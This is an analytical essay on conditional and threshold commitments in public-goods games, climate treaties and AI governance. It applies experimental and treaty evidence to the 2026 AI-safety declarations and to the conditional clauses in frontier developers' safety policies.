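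Suppose that all five players already contribute, out of habit or because a law at home requires it, and that each then reserves the right to stop if anyone else stops. If one player stops, the other four stop too and the group gets nothing, whereas without the reservations they would have carried on and the group would have got 4.0 in total. A false alarm is just as damaging. If each player has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to have stopped in a given round, at least one will appear to have stopped in 23 per cent of rounds. A party that wants to save money also has a motive to treat a rival's minor lapse as a serious one.

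Reservations, which some AI developers have also written into their safety policies, can still be useful as a deterrent. In the repeated game, the threat to stop contributing kept the players contributing. But a reservation that deters nobody only lowers total contributions.

People seem to make their contributions depend on what others do, even when they don't say so. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) reports that players in the typical laboratory game contribute something in the first round and then less and less, because they see others looking after themselves and dislike being exploited. The book similarly predicted that the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate target and reviews it later, would probably ratchet cooperation down instead of up through those reviews.

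### One commitment for everyone

The book's editors, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft, proposed a common commitment instead, under the slogan "I will if you will". They illustrate it with a game in which ten players have $10 each. Money placed in a common pot doubles and is split equally, so every dollar returns 20 cents to each player. If the pledges are independent, a selfish player pledges nothing.

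Under the common commitment, everyone pledges at the same time and a referee makes all ten pay the lowest amount that anyone pledged. If that amount is x, each player ends with 10 + x dollars. A player whose pledge is the lowest gains by raising it, and for anyone else a higher pledge changes nothing. Pledging the full $10 is therefore at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each ends with $20. (It is also an equilibrium for everyone to pledge nothing, since no player can change that outcome alone, but nobody gains from being in it.)

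Cooperation is easier in the game than in diplomacy for two reasons. All ten players have to take part, whereas a country can refuse. The players are also identical, while a real group may include a country that gains little from the common effort and would hold everyone to a low pledge. Cramton and colleagues would deal with such a country by having a coalition of the willing set the level by supermajority vote, but countries outside the coalition can then free-ride on it.

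They also argue that a common commitment needs a single number that means the same for every party. The Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for dividing emission cuts among countries, agreed on none, and then asked each country to submit its own figure. The editors prefer a minimum price on carbon emissions. Each country would choose how to charge it and would keep the revenue.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea in a Munich laboratory in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. Groups of four negotiated in one of three ways. Members differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project, and anyone could decline to take part. The table gives investment as a percentage of the best level for the group, and participation when agreements were binding.

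| What the group negotiated | Took part | Investment, binding | Investment, not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member sets its own amount | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each member, agreed unanimously | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all, set by the lowest proposal | 82% | 83% | 52% |

The single minimum did better without enforcement than the other two methods did with it. Negotiating a separate amount for each member did poorly mainly because only 43 per cent of those negotiations produced a deal, although the deals were ambitious. Participation was higher than pure self-interest would suggest, since anyone who stayed out could have benefited from the others' investment without investing.

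In a further experiment, the four members were identical and the single minimum lost its advantage. Investment was 57 per cent with a single minimum and 58 per cent with separate amounts. A single number evidently helps because unequal parties don't have to argue about how much each should contribute. Frontier AI developers are very unequal, which suggests that they would also do better to negotiate over one number, if they could find a suitable one. The share of computing power used for safety is an obvious candidate, but in Gan's model it achieved little unless the developers also limited their speed.

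### Letting each party set its own condition

In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied a rule that lets each player choose how many others must contribute before it does. A player can also agree to contribute unconditionally or refuse. A computer then picks the largest group of contributors whose conditions are all met. If three players each require two other contributors, a fourth requires four, and a fifth refuses, the first three contribute. If those three had each required three others, nobody would have contributed.

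In the five-player example, this rule has equilibria with zero, three, four or five contributors. Without it, no equilibrium had more than three. Four is now possible because players can make themselves pivotal, whereas before that depended on the numbers in the example. Each of the four can contribute only on condition that three others do, so if one withdraws, the rest do too.

Reischmann and Oechssler also proved which outcomes should last when people play repeatedly. They assume that players avoid any offer that makes them worse off immediately, or that might oblige them to contribute for less than they already get. Groups then settle only on outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which doesn't always require everybody to contribute. With a benefit of 0.4 per contribution, even the trio qualifies, because its two outsiders get 1.2 each and would fall to 1.0 if everybody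 contributed. With a benefit of 0.6, the outsiders get 1.8 and would rise to 2.0, so only groups of four or five should last.

The experiment used the more favorable figure of 0.6. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, reported results from 195 people who played in groups of five for 20 rounds. When everyone knew what everyone else stood to gain, 93 per cent of players in groups that could make conditional commitments contributed in the second half of the game, compared with 60 per cent in groups that could only contribute or refuse. In another version, each player had a one-in-five chance of gaining nothing from the project and knew only their own position. Among those who stood to gain, the rates were 81 and 53 per cent. Toward the end of that version, some players tried to free-ride on a working arrangement and brought it down completely, because every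 contributor was pivotal.

In a later version of the rule, each player promises to give x if the group gives y in total. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, found that when players had full information, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient and people gave more than under ordinary voluntary giving. When players did not know each other's benefits, voluntary giving did equally well. This is discouraging for AI, because rival developers disagree about the danger and can only guess how much the others would give up to reduce it.

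### Punishment in proportion to the shortfall

A laboratory computer carries out conditional pledges automatically. States and rival companies have to carry them out themselves, and, as Barrett warned, they may prefer to forgive a cheat because punishing it hurts them too. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, found a way round this. Their rule keeps the group's total constant after a shortfall and shifts the burden toward whoever fell short:

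next obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose players in the five-player example can contribute any amount, each has a target of 1, and a total above 5 brings no further benefit. One player, A, contributes nothing for a round. Its shortfall is 1, which is 0.8 above the average of 0.2. With a factor of 1.25, A owes 1 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 2 in the next round, and the others owe 0.75 each, so the total is still 5. A gained 0.6 by skipping its contribution and must now contribute 1 more than usual, so it loses by cheating if it values the next round at more than 0.6 times the present one. The other four each contribute 0.25 less when they punish A, so they have no incentive to forgive it. Once A has made its larger contribution, everyone owes 1 again.

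If A never contributes, its obligation grows by 1 each round while the others' obligations shrink, reaching zero in the fifth round. If the others stay at zero from then on, and each round is worth 0.8 times the one before, A gets a total of about 3.3 by cheating forever, compared with 5 by cooperating.

Heitzig and colleagues proved that when all players follow the rule, no player or group can gain by departing from it or persuade the others to change it. They did not test the rule on people. The proof requires that everyone's contributions become public after each round, that an extra unit of effort costs every player the same, and that the players have already agreed on their targets. It also allows the punishers' contributions to fall without limit, even below zero, if a player keeps cheating.

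The Kyoto Protocol's penalty raised the offending country's later obligation but left other countries' obligations unchanged. As Heitzig and colleagues point out, this pushes total obligations above the efficient level, giving every country a reason to renegotiate. Their own rule would suit emissions better than AI safety. Cutting an extra tonne of carbon dioxide next year largely makes up for emitting an extra tonne this year, but a developer whose untested model has caused a disaster cannot make up for it by doing extra tests on the next one.

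### One leader and several followers

In climate diplomacy, conditional offers have often come from a single party that hoped to lead. Suppose each party gives up 1 to contribute, and each contribution gives every party 0.4. If A alone offers to contribute on the condition that B does, B would lose 0.2 overall by accepting, so it declines. If A and C both make the offer, B would gain 0.2, so it accepts. To persuade B alone, A would have to offer a double contribution, which would leave A with a loss of 0.8 unless others followed.

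Laboratory evidence also suggests that the size of the offer matters. In Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, one leader made conditional promises to three followers. The promises could raise contributions if they were credible and if carrying them out made a substantial difference to the followers' welfare. But neither credibility nor the size of that difference had a significant effect when the leader gained disproportionately from the group's efforts. This is bad news for the leading AI company. If it offers to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too, they know it stands to keep its lead.

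### The European Union's offer

In 2010 the European Union pledged to raise its target for 2020 from a 20 per cent cut in emissions, relative to 1990, to a 30 per cent cut. It would do so if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, in line with their responsibilities and abilities. The EU never decided that they had met these conditions, and its target stayed at 20 per cent. Cramton and colleagues observe that China's pledge after the 2009 Copenhagen summit matched what analysts already considered business as usual, and that India's was weaker still.

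Better wording might not have made the offer work. The extra ten points came to a little over half a billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world emissions, which was a small reward for a country asked to rebuild its energy system. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, estimated how far a cut by one major emitter would reduce the cost of cuts for the others. Each would save a little, but seemingly not enough to change anyone's policy. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an offer from one would at least cover a much larger share of the total activity.

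The conditions were still a problem because countries differ in wealth, growth and past emissions, so there are many ways to define a comparable cut. The EU alone judged whether others had made one, and a government considering doing more could not be sure that its effort would trigger the extra European cut. In the experiment Hovi describes in *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment*, by contrast, the leader states what it will contribute if the followers give, on average, at least half of what they have, and what it will contribute if they don't. A computer then carries out whichever promise applies.

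### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

Conditional offers have since become common. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, counted more than 120 countries whose national pledges under the Paris Agreement depended explicitly on money from abroad or on other countries' policies. Low- and middle-income countries routinely ask for financial and technical help. A pledge that depends on such help is an offer to cut emissions if somebody else pays, rather than an offer of "I will if you will".

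Aklin and colleagues asked more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries how they would respond to hypothetical pledges from abroad. Conditional pledges did not make people want larger emissions cuts at home. Only an unconditional pledge that went beyond what the respondent already favored had any effect, and the effect was slight. When respondents chose which poorer country should receive aid, a conditional pledge usually counted against a country unless the country had also promised a lot unconditionally. People may have taken the condition as a sign that the country was not serious.

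These were survey answers, and governments may respond to offers that voters ignore. Still, the findings cast some doubt on the theory. Aklin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people did not want their own country to do less after learning that others had fallen short. If voters are less inclined than players in a laboratory to cut back when others fall short, the prediction that cooperation under Paris would steadily decline is less certain. A government that makes its effort conditional may then be doing less than its own public wants. Aklin and colleagues suggest that such pledges serve mainly to reassure voters at home that they are getting a fair deal.

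Credibility is the hardest of these problems to fix, because others must believe both that the party making a conditional pledge will do more if they act and that it won't if they don't. The second is hard to believe of a party that cares about the problem, as those making such pledges usually do. By 2020, a year of pandemic lockdowns, the European Union's emissions had fallen to roughly 30 per cent below their 1990 level, although in the EU's own view nobody had met the condition of its pledge.

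## Commitments that take effect once enough parties join

A threshold commitment binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has made it, and then it binds all of them at once. Most large treaties work this way, and so do crowdfunding sites. The test is a count of parties, whereas the European Union alone judged whether other countries had met the condition of its 30 per cent offer.

### Assurance contracts

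Economists call the private version an assurance contract. Backers of a Kickstarter project, for instance, pay only if pledges reach the project's goal by a deadline. In the five-player example, a contract that takes effect only with all five signatures is as safe to sign as a pledge to contribute only if everyone does.

A contract that is safe to sign may still get no signatures. A player who expects somebody else to refuse gets 0 whether it signs or not. If signing has any downside of its own, such as a fight in a national parliament, that player will not sign. If all five think this way, the contract fails, although each would have gained 1.0.

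*The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, proposes a remedy in which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signs if too few others do. If the payment is 0.1, a player who signs gets 1.0 if the other four sign and 0.1 if they don't, while a player who refuses gets 0 in both cases. Signing is better whatever the others do, which is what "dominant" means in game theory. All five therefore sign, and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor could also charge each player 0.2 when all five sign, collecting 1.0 in total, because each player would still keep 0.8.

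The payment works this well only when the contract requires every player to sign. If three signatures are enough, a player who expects three others to sign gets 0.6 by joining them and 1.2 by staying out, and the sponsor's promise doesn't change that. A small payment also can't persuade a player who loses from the deal itself. A player who gains only 0.1 from each contribution ends with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when all five contribute, so it refuses, and the sponsor owes 0.4 to the other four.

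It is hard to see who the sponsor would be among states. Only a very large payment would interest a great power or a frontier developer, and a sponsor that misjudged one party would have to pay all the rest.

### How high to set the threshold

If an agreement among five players takes effect only when all five sign, none of them can free-ride, but any one of them can block it. If each player has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing for reasons outside the game, such as a change of government, all five sign only 59 per cent of the time. If there are ten players and all must sign, the chance falls to 35 per cent.

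With a threshold of three, the agreement can take effect even if two of the five parties refuse. It forms easily if everyone knows which three have to sign, perhaps because the other two have already refused in public. Each signatory then gets 0.2 and each outsider gets 1.2, as in the stable coalition. But if nobody knows who will sign, all five may hold back in the hope of being outsiders. The table assumes that all five sign with the same probability. For thresholds below five, this is the probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive.

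| Signatures needed | Total gain if exactly that many sign | Chance that each player signs | Chance that the contract takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 31% | 18% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 80% | 74% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

So a lower threshold can make failure more likely, because each player has less reason to think its signature matters. Tabarrok's payment helps somewhat. At 0.1, it raises the 18 per cent to about 34 per cent.

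However, the players may not stick to a threshold of five. If A refuses to sign, the other four still gain by signing a new contract among themselves, and if A foresees this, it will refuse. The players stop being tempted to rewrite the contract only when the threshold is three. A high threshold therefore holds a group together only if its members are convinced that nobody will lower it later. Treaties have a small advantage here because a new text requires a new round of ratifications.

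Departures cause similar trouble. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A player could sign, wait for the contract to bind the others, withdraw, and get a payoff of 1.6. To keep everyone pivotal, a treaty would need a second clause that releases the remaining members when a party leaves.

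### What entry rules have done in practice

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | 11 months |
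| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 states listed by name | Not in effect after 30 years |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only once at least eleven countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for a set share of world consumption. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of countries, because eleven small countries could have ratified without doing much for the ozone layer. It also protected the first countries to ratify, because the treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a small group of members would have cut themselves off from most of the market. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, with members that accounted for more than 80 per cent of consumption.

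The Montreal Protocol was not a hard test of a threshold, though. A US government cost-benefit study had found that cuts were worth making for the United States even if no other country made any, so the threshold rule reassured a country that already wanted to act.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if it was ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent, so when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, 63.9 per cent remained. Without Russia's 17.4 per cent, the others could reach at most 46.5 per cent, so Russia could block the treaty. Once Australia also stayed out, Japan could block it too, with 8.5 per cent.

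Russia used its position to win concessions, even though its surplus emission allowances ("hot air") meant the treaty required no cuts from it. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the treaty that November, and it took effect in February 2005.

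Still, a threshold of 100 per cent would have ended the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The 1996 test-ban treaty is close to that extreme, because it cannot take effect until all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors or research programmes ratify it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The Paris Agreement passed its threshold quickly, but each country had set its own target, so joining required little beyond what governments had already decided to do.

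### When the danger has a threshold of its own

A threshold can also arise naturally. If disaster strikes only when the group's total effort falls short of some amount, every contributor may be pivotal even without a treaty. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested such a threshold in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They gave six students €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, half of the group's combined money, the students kept what they had left. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

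| Chance of losing the money | Expected payout if everyone gives half | Expected payout if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Even at 90 per cent, where cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing, half the groups failed. They failed narrowly, which suggests that the students wanted to reach the target but waited too long for each other to pay.

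Milinski's students knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined what happens when people don't know this. Ten players could each contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

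If everyone contributes 15 chips, a player who gives one chip fewer saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody wants to hold back. This changes if the players know only that the danger point lies between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. In that range, giving one chip fewer still saves the player €1, but it raises the risk of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the same €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so all ten players would do best if they all gave everything they had.

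The players behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Most groups that knew the danger point raised enough to stay safe, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that knew only the range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, did not have this effect. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided disaster, and wide ones, where they almost never did.

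AI developers are on the wrong side of that line. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, or how much safety work would prevent it, and the developers disagree about both. Many of them have publicly agreed that the outcome could be catastrophic, but that resembles agreement on the size of the loss, which was not what mattered in the experiment. Better tests of dangerous capabilities could help, but a modest improvement might not narrow the range of uncertainty enough to change anyone's behaviour.

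Negotiators can, however, write a threshold that everyone knows exactly, such as a rule that a treaty takes effect with 55 parties, even if the danger point is uncertain. Such a rule can make parties pivotal to the agreement when nobody can tell whether they are pivotal to avoiding disaster. But it can't determine how much each member should do after joining.

### Who would be pivotal in an AI treaty

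A count of countries would be a poor threshold for AI, because ratification by fifty-five countries with no frontier developer would not change frontier development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international rules can focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because frontier training needs enormous data centres and a steady supply of the best chips. Many steps of that supply chain have only one to three companies.

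A threshold could instead count companies, which are closer to the source of the danger. But a fixed list goes out of date when a newcomer catches up, and it gives every company on it a veto. Governments would also have to ratify and enforce the treaty, and a single government may be responsible for several of the companies. If the US government required its developers to slow down, nobody would need to persuade each one separately.

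Computing power is the nearest equivalent to consumption in the Montreal Protocol. It is physical, expensive and fairly easy to count, but few countries have much of it. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample of large AI machines in March 2025, and China 15 per cent. With those shares, the United States could satisfy a two-thirds rule by itself, and China's participation would be needed only if the threshold were higher than 85 per cent. The result would also depend on whether the treaty attributed chips to the country where they are located or to the company that uses them.

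The most promising rule would probably require both the United States and China to join, along with enough other states to account for a set share of the rest of the world's computing power. No other state could block the agreement alone, and neither of the two leading powers would have to restrain its developers before the other did.

Each of the two would have a veto, though, and Russia's example suggests that a party with a veto will ask for something in return for joining. China's most likely request is relief from American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rules out that trade in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He may get both if China fears an accident enough to want a deal for its own sake. If it doesn't, easing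 the restrictions is the obvious concession for it to demand.

### A treaty triggered by danger

The best-known proposal with "conditional" in its name is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would require states to pause the development of a model that proves too dangerous. This is an if-then commitment, a promise that depends on what a model can do rather than on what other parties do.

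Under the treaty, states would agree on a threshold for training computation, and any model above it would come under supervision. Government AI safety institutes would test these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings, while accredited private auditors checked the developer's security and management. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to ensure that its development stopped.

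The proposal's threshold applies to computation, not to the number of parties that join. Earlier proposals for international agreements had put the figure anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes choose and revise it, partly because better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with less computation.

They write that the treaty could be effective only if the United States and China joined. Yet their recommendations set no minimum number of parties and don't require those two countries to join before the treaty takes effect. If a handful of smaller states brought it into effect, their developers would have to stop when a test found danger, while developers elsewhere could carry on and still benefit from that restraint.

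Unlike a participation threshold, a condition based on danger could let governments that disagree about how serious the risk is accept the same text. A government that thinks the risk is exaggerated gives up little by signing, because it expects never to have to pause anything. But the duty to pause takes effect at the worst moment, when a developer has just built something very powerful and its government has the most to gain from ignoring the result.

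The decision would also rest on a disputed judgement. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the testing of AI models is immature, and they cite the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report a concern that only a country's own institute may get the access and security clearance needed to test that country's most sensitive models. Other members would then have to rely on that institute's findings, and it would come under pressure not to report anything that would halt a national champion.

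Negotiators could combine the two conditions, so that the duty to pause began only after the United States and China had both ratified. This would protect careful states from being exploited, but nobody would have to pause until the slower of the two had ratified, however dangerous the models became in the meantime. A sensible compromise would apply the less burdensome duties, such as testing and reporting, from the first signature and keep the participation threshold for the duty to pause.

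### What governments agreed in late 2026

AI diplomacy became much busier in the autumn of 2026, but none of the main initiatives used a participation threshold. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Under the Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and the risks they are aware of, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments promise to protect whistleblowers, and both groups intend to share warnings of serious incidents.

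The declaration's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ten companies, and left the text open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) then added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were on both lists.

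Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text is too weak, Stanciuc also reports. The text sets no common limit on risk.

Nothing in the Paris Call depends on who else joins. That made it easy to sign and easy to ignore, since no government or company could delay it by staying out. Under a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, it would have needed at least eleven states with two thirds of the world's computing power to take effect. Only nine states joined, and they could not have reached two thirds without the United States. The lack of a threshold does little harm for promises this mild, because OpenAI loses little to Google by disclosing a model's known risks. It would matter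 more for a promise to slow down, because a company that kept one could fall behind competitors that had not joined.

Separately, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Bessent later said the two countries also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

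An incident channel has a threshold of two only in the trivial sense that it needs both countries. Neither the US nor China promised to restrain its developers if the other did the same, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A leader who reasons this way may not accept even a conditional offer, because a joint slowdown would also give up part of what he wants from the race.

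Two months after the summit, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would at least give a later conditional pledge specific requirements to refer to.

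Britain hopes to bring both powers into a wider agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters in September that Britain's ties with the European Union, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four aims: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

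The announcement contains no participation condition, but the G20 works by consensus, so in practice any member could block or weaken a joint text. Groups that need unanimity usually get it by asking for little, as the climate negotiators did.

Britain has come closer to making its own AI legislation conditional on an international agreement. The government will seek such an agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. It has not said that it will refuse to legislate if the talks fail. Waiting might avoid burdening only British companies, but it puts little pressure on the United States or China, because neither is likely to sign an agreement to get a British law passed.

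The broadest appeal has come from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who has long called for international guardrails on AI. His appeal commits no government to act, even if others do.

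## What AI companies have promised, and on what conditions

Governments left conditions out of their AI declarations in 2026, but the leading AI companies had already written some into their safety policies. These policies set out the precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable. Whether a policy gives rivals a reason to be careful depends on the conditions attached to each promise.

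Some of these promises are unconditional. Others are if-then commitments, which depend on what a model can do, or conditional pledges, which depend on what rivals do. A release clause frees a company from an earlier promise if its rivals are less careful.

Developers know little about each other's precautions, so it matters a good deal whether a company makes a conditional pledge or adopts a release clause. A conditional pledge requires nothing of the company until it has evidence that rivals have safeguards, whereas a release clause requires it to keep its own safeguards until it has evidence that rivals lack them.

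### Promises tied to the model

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and alert the others, who would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. Because the others would pause too, the developer that found the danger would not fall behind its rivals. Enforcement would range from public pressure alone in the weakest version to law in the strongest.

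The companies adopted the testing and pausing but not the coordination. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky described their policies as if-then commitments and gave an example. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from extracting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model. A developer that could not do both should not deploy or even store the model.

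OpenAI's policy was to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols, if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky noted that responsible developers might keep these promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

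At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a similar promise together. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI among the signatories. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

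The promise is strong on paper and doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But each company chose its own threshold, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and could change its approach if it publicly explained why. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a high threshold. It would lose nothing by doing so, because the other fifteen had not made their own restraint conditional on its choice.

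### Ways out in 2025

By May 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all left themselves room to do less on safety if rivals were less careful. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a global public good. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless every relevant developer took them. It also warned that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did.

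OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was more exact about when the company could relax its commitments. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could drop below the other. But a third company that released a dangerous model with weak safeguards could lead both to lower theirs.

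The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was strict, but a footnote gave the company a way out of its commitments. Under the policy, Anthropic had to provide stronger safeguards once a model crossed a danger threshold. If it could not provide them quickly enough, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

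The footnote covered the possibility of another developer passing the same threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote that in that case "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Each company in a careless industry can say that it adds only a little risk, and each may be right. But the combined risk can be very large, and this reasoning produces free-riding. A release clause avoids the problem only if the prospect of its use keeps rivals careful, and saying that a company "might" use it gives them a weak reason to be careful.

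### How Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a new version in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, the new version turned some of the old unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. In the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

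These are the main promises that remain:

| What Anthropic promises | When it applies | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Always | Nothing |
| Keep protections against misuse for weapons at least as strong as its current ones | A model could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | The model |
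| Delay its work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | The model and rivals |
| Match its rivals' overall reduction of risk, delaying its work if necessary | Every rival with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The model and rivals |
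| Make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, though not necessarily by delaying | The safeguard would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Rivals |

Anthropic has promised to delay when it is far ahead, which is when delay would hurt it least. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when competitive pressure begins. It could still be valuable, because a leader with time to spare is well placed to be careful. But a rival that wanted to keep the promise in force would have to stay well behind Anthropic, which it has little reason to do.

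Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is a true conditional pledge, but its condition is hard to meet. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model is being careful, so one reckless or secretive developer anywhere in the world can keep it from applying.

Anthropic shifted the burden of proof between 2025 and 2026. Its old policy kept the safeguards in force until a rival was shown to be careless, whereas its new pledge takes effect only when all the relevant rivals have been shown to be careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether that condition is met and will have to use its judgement.

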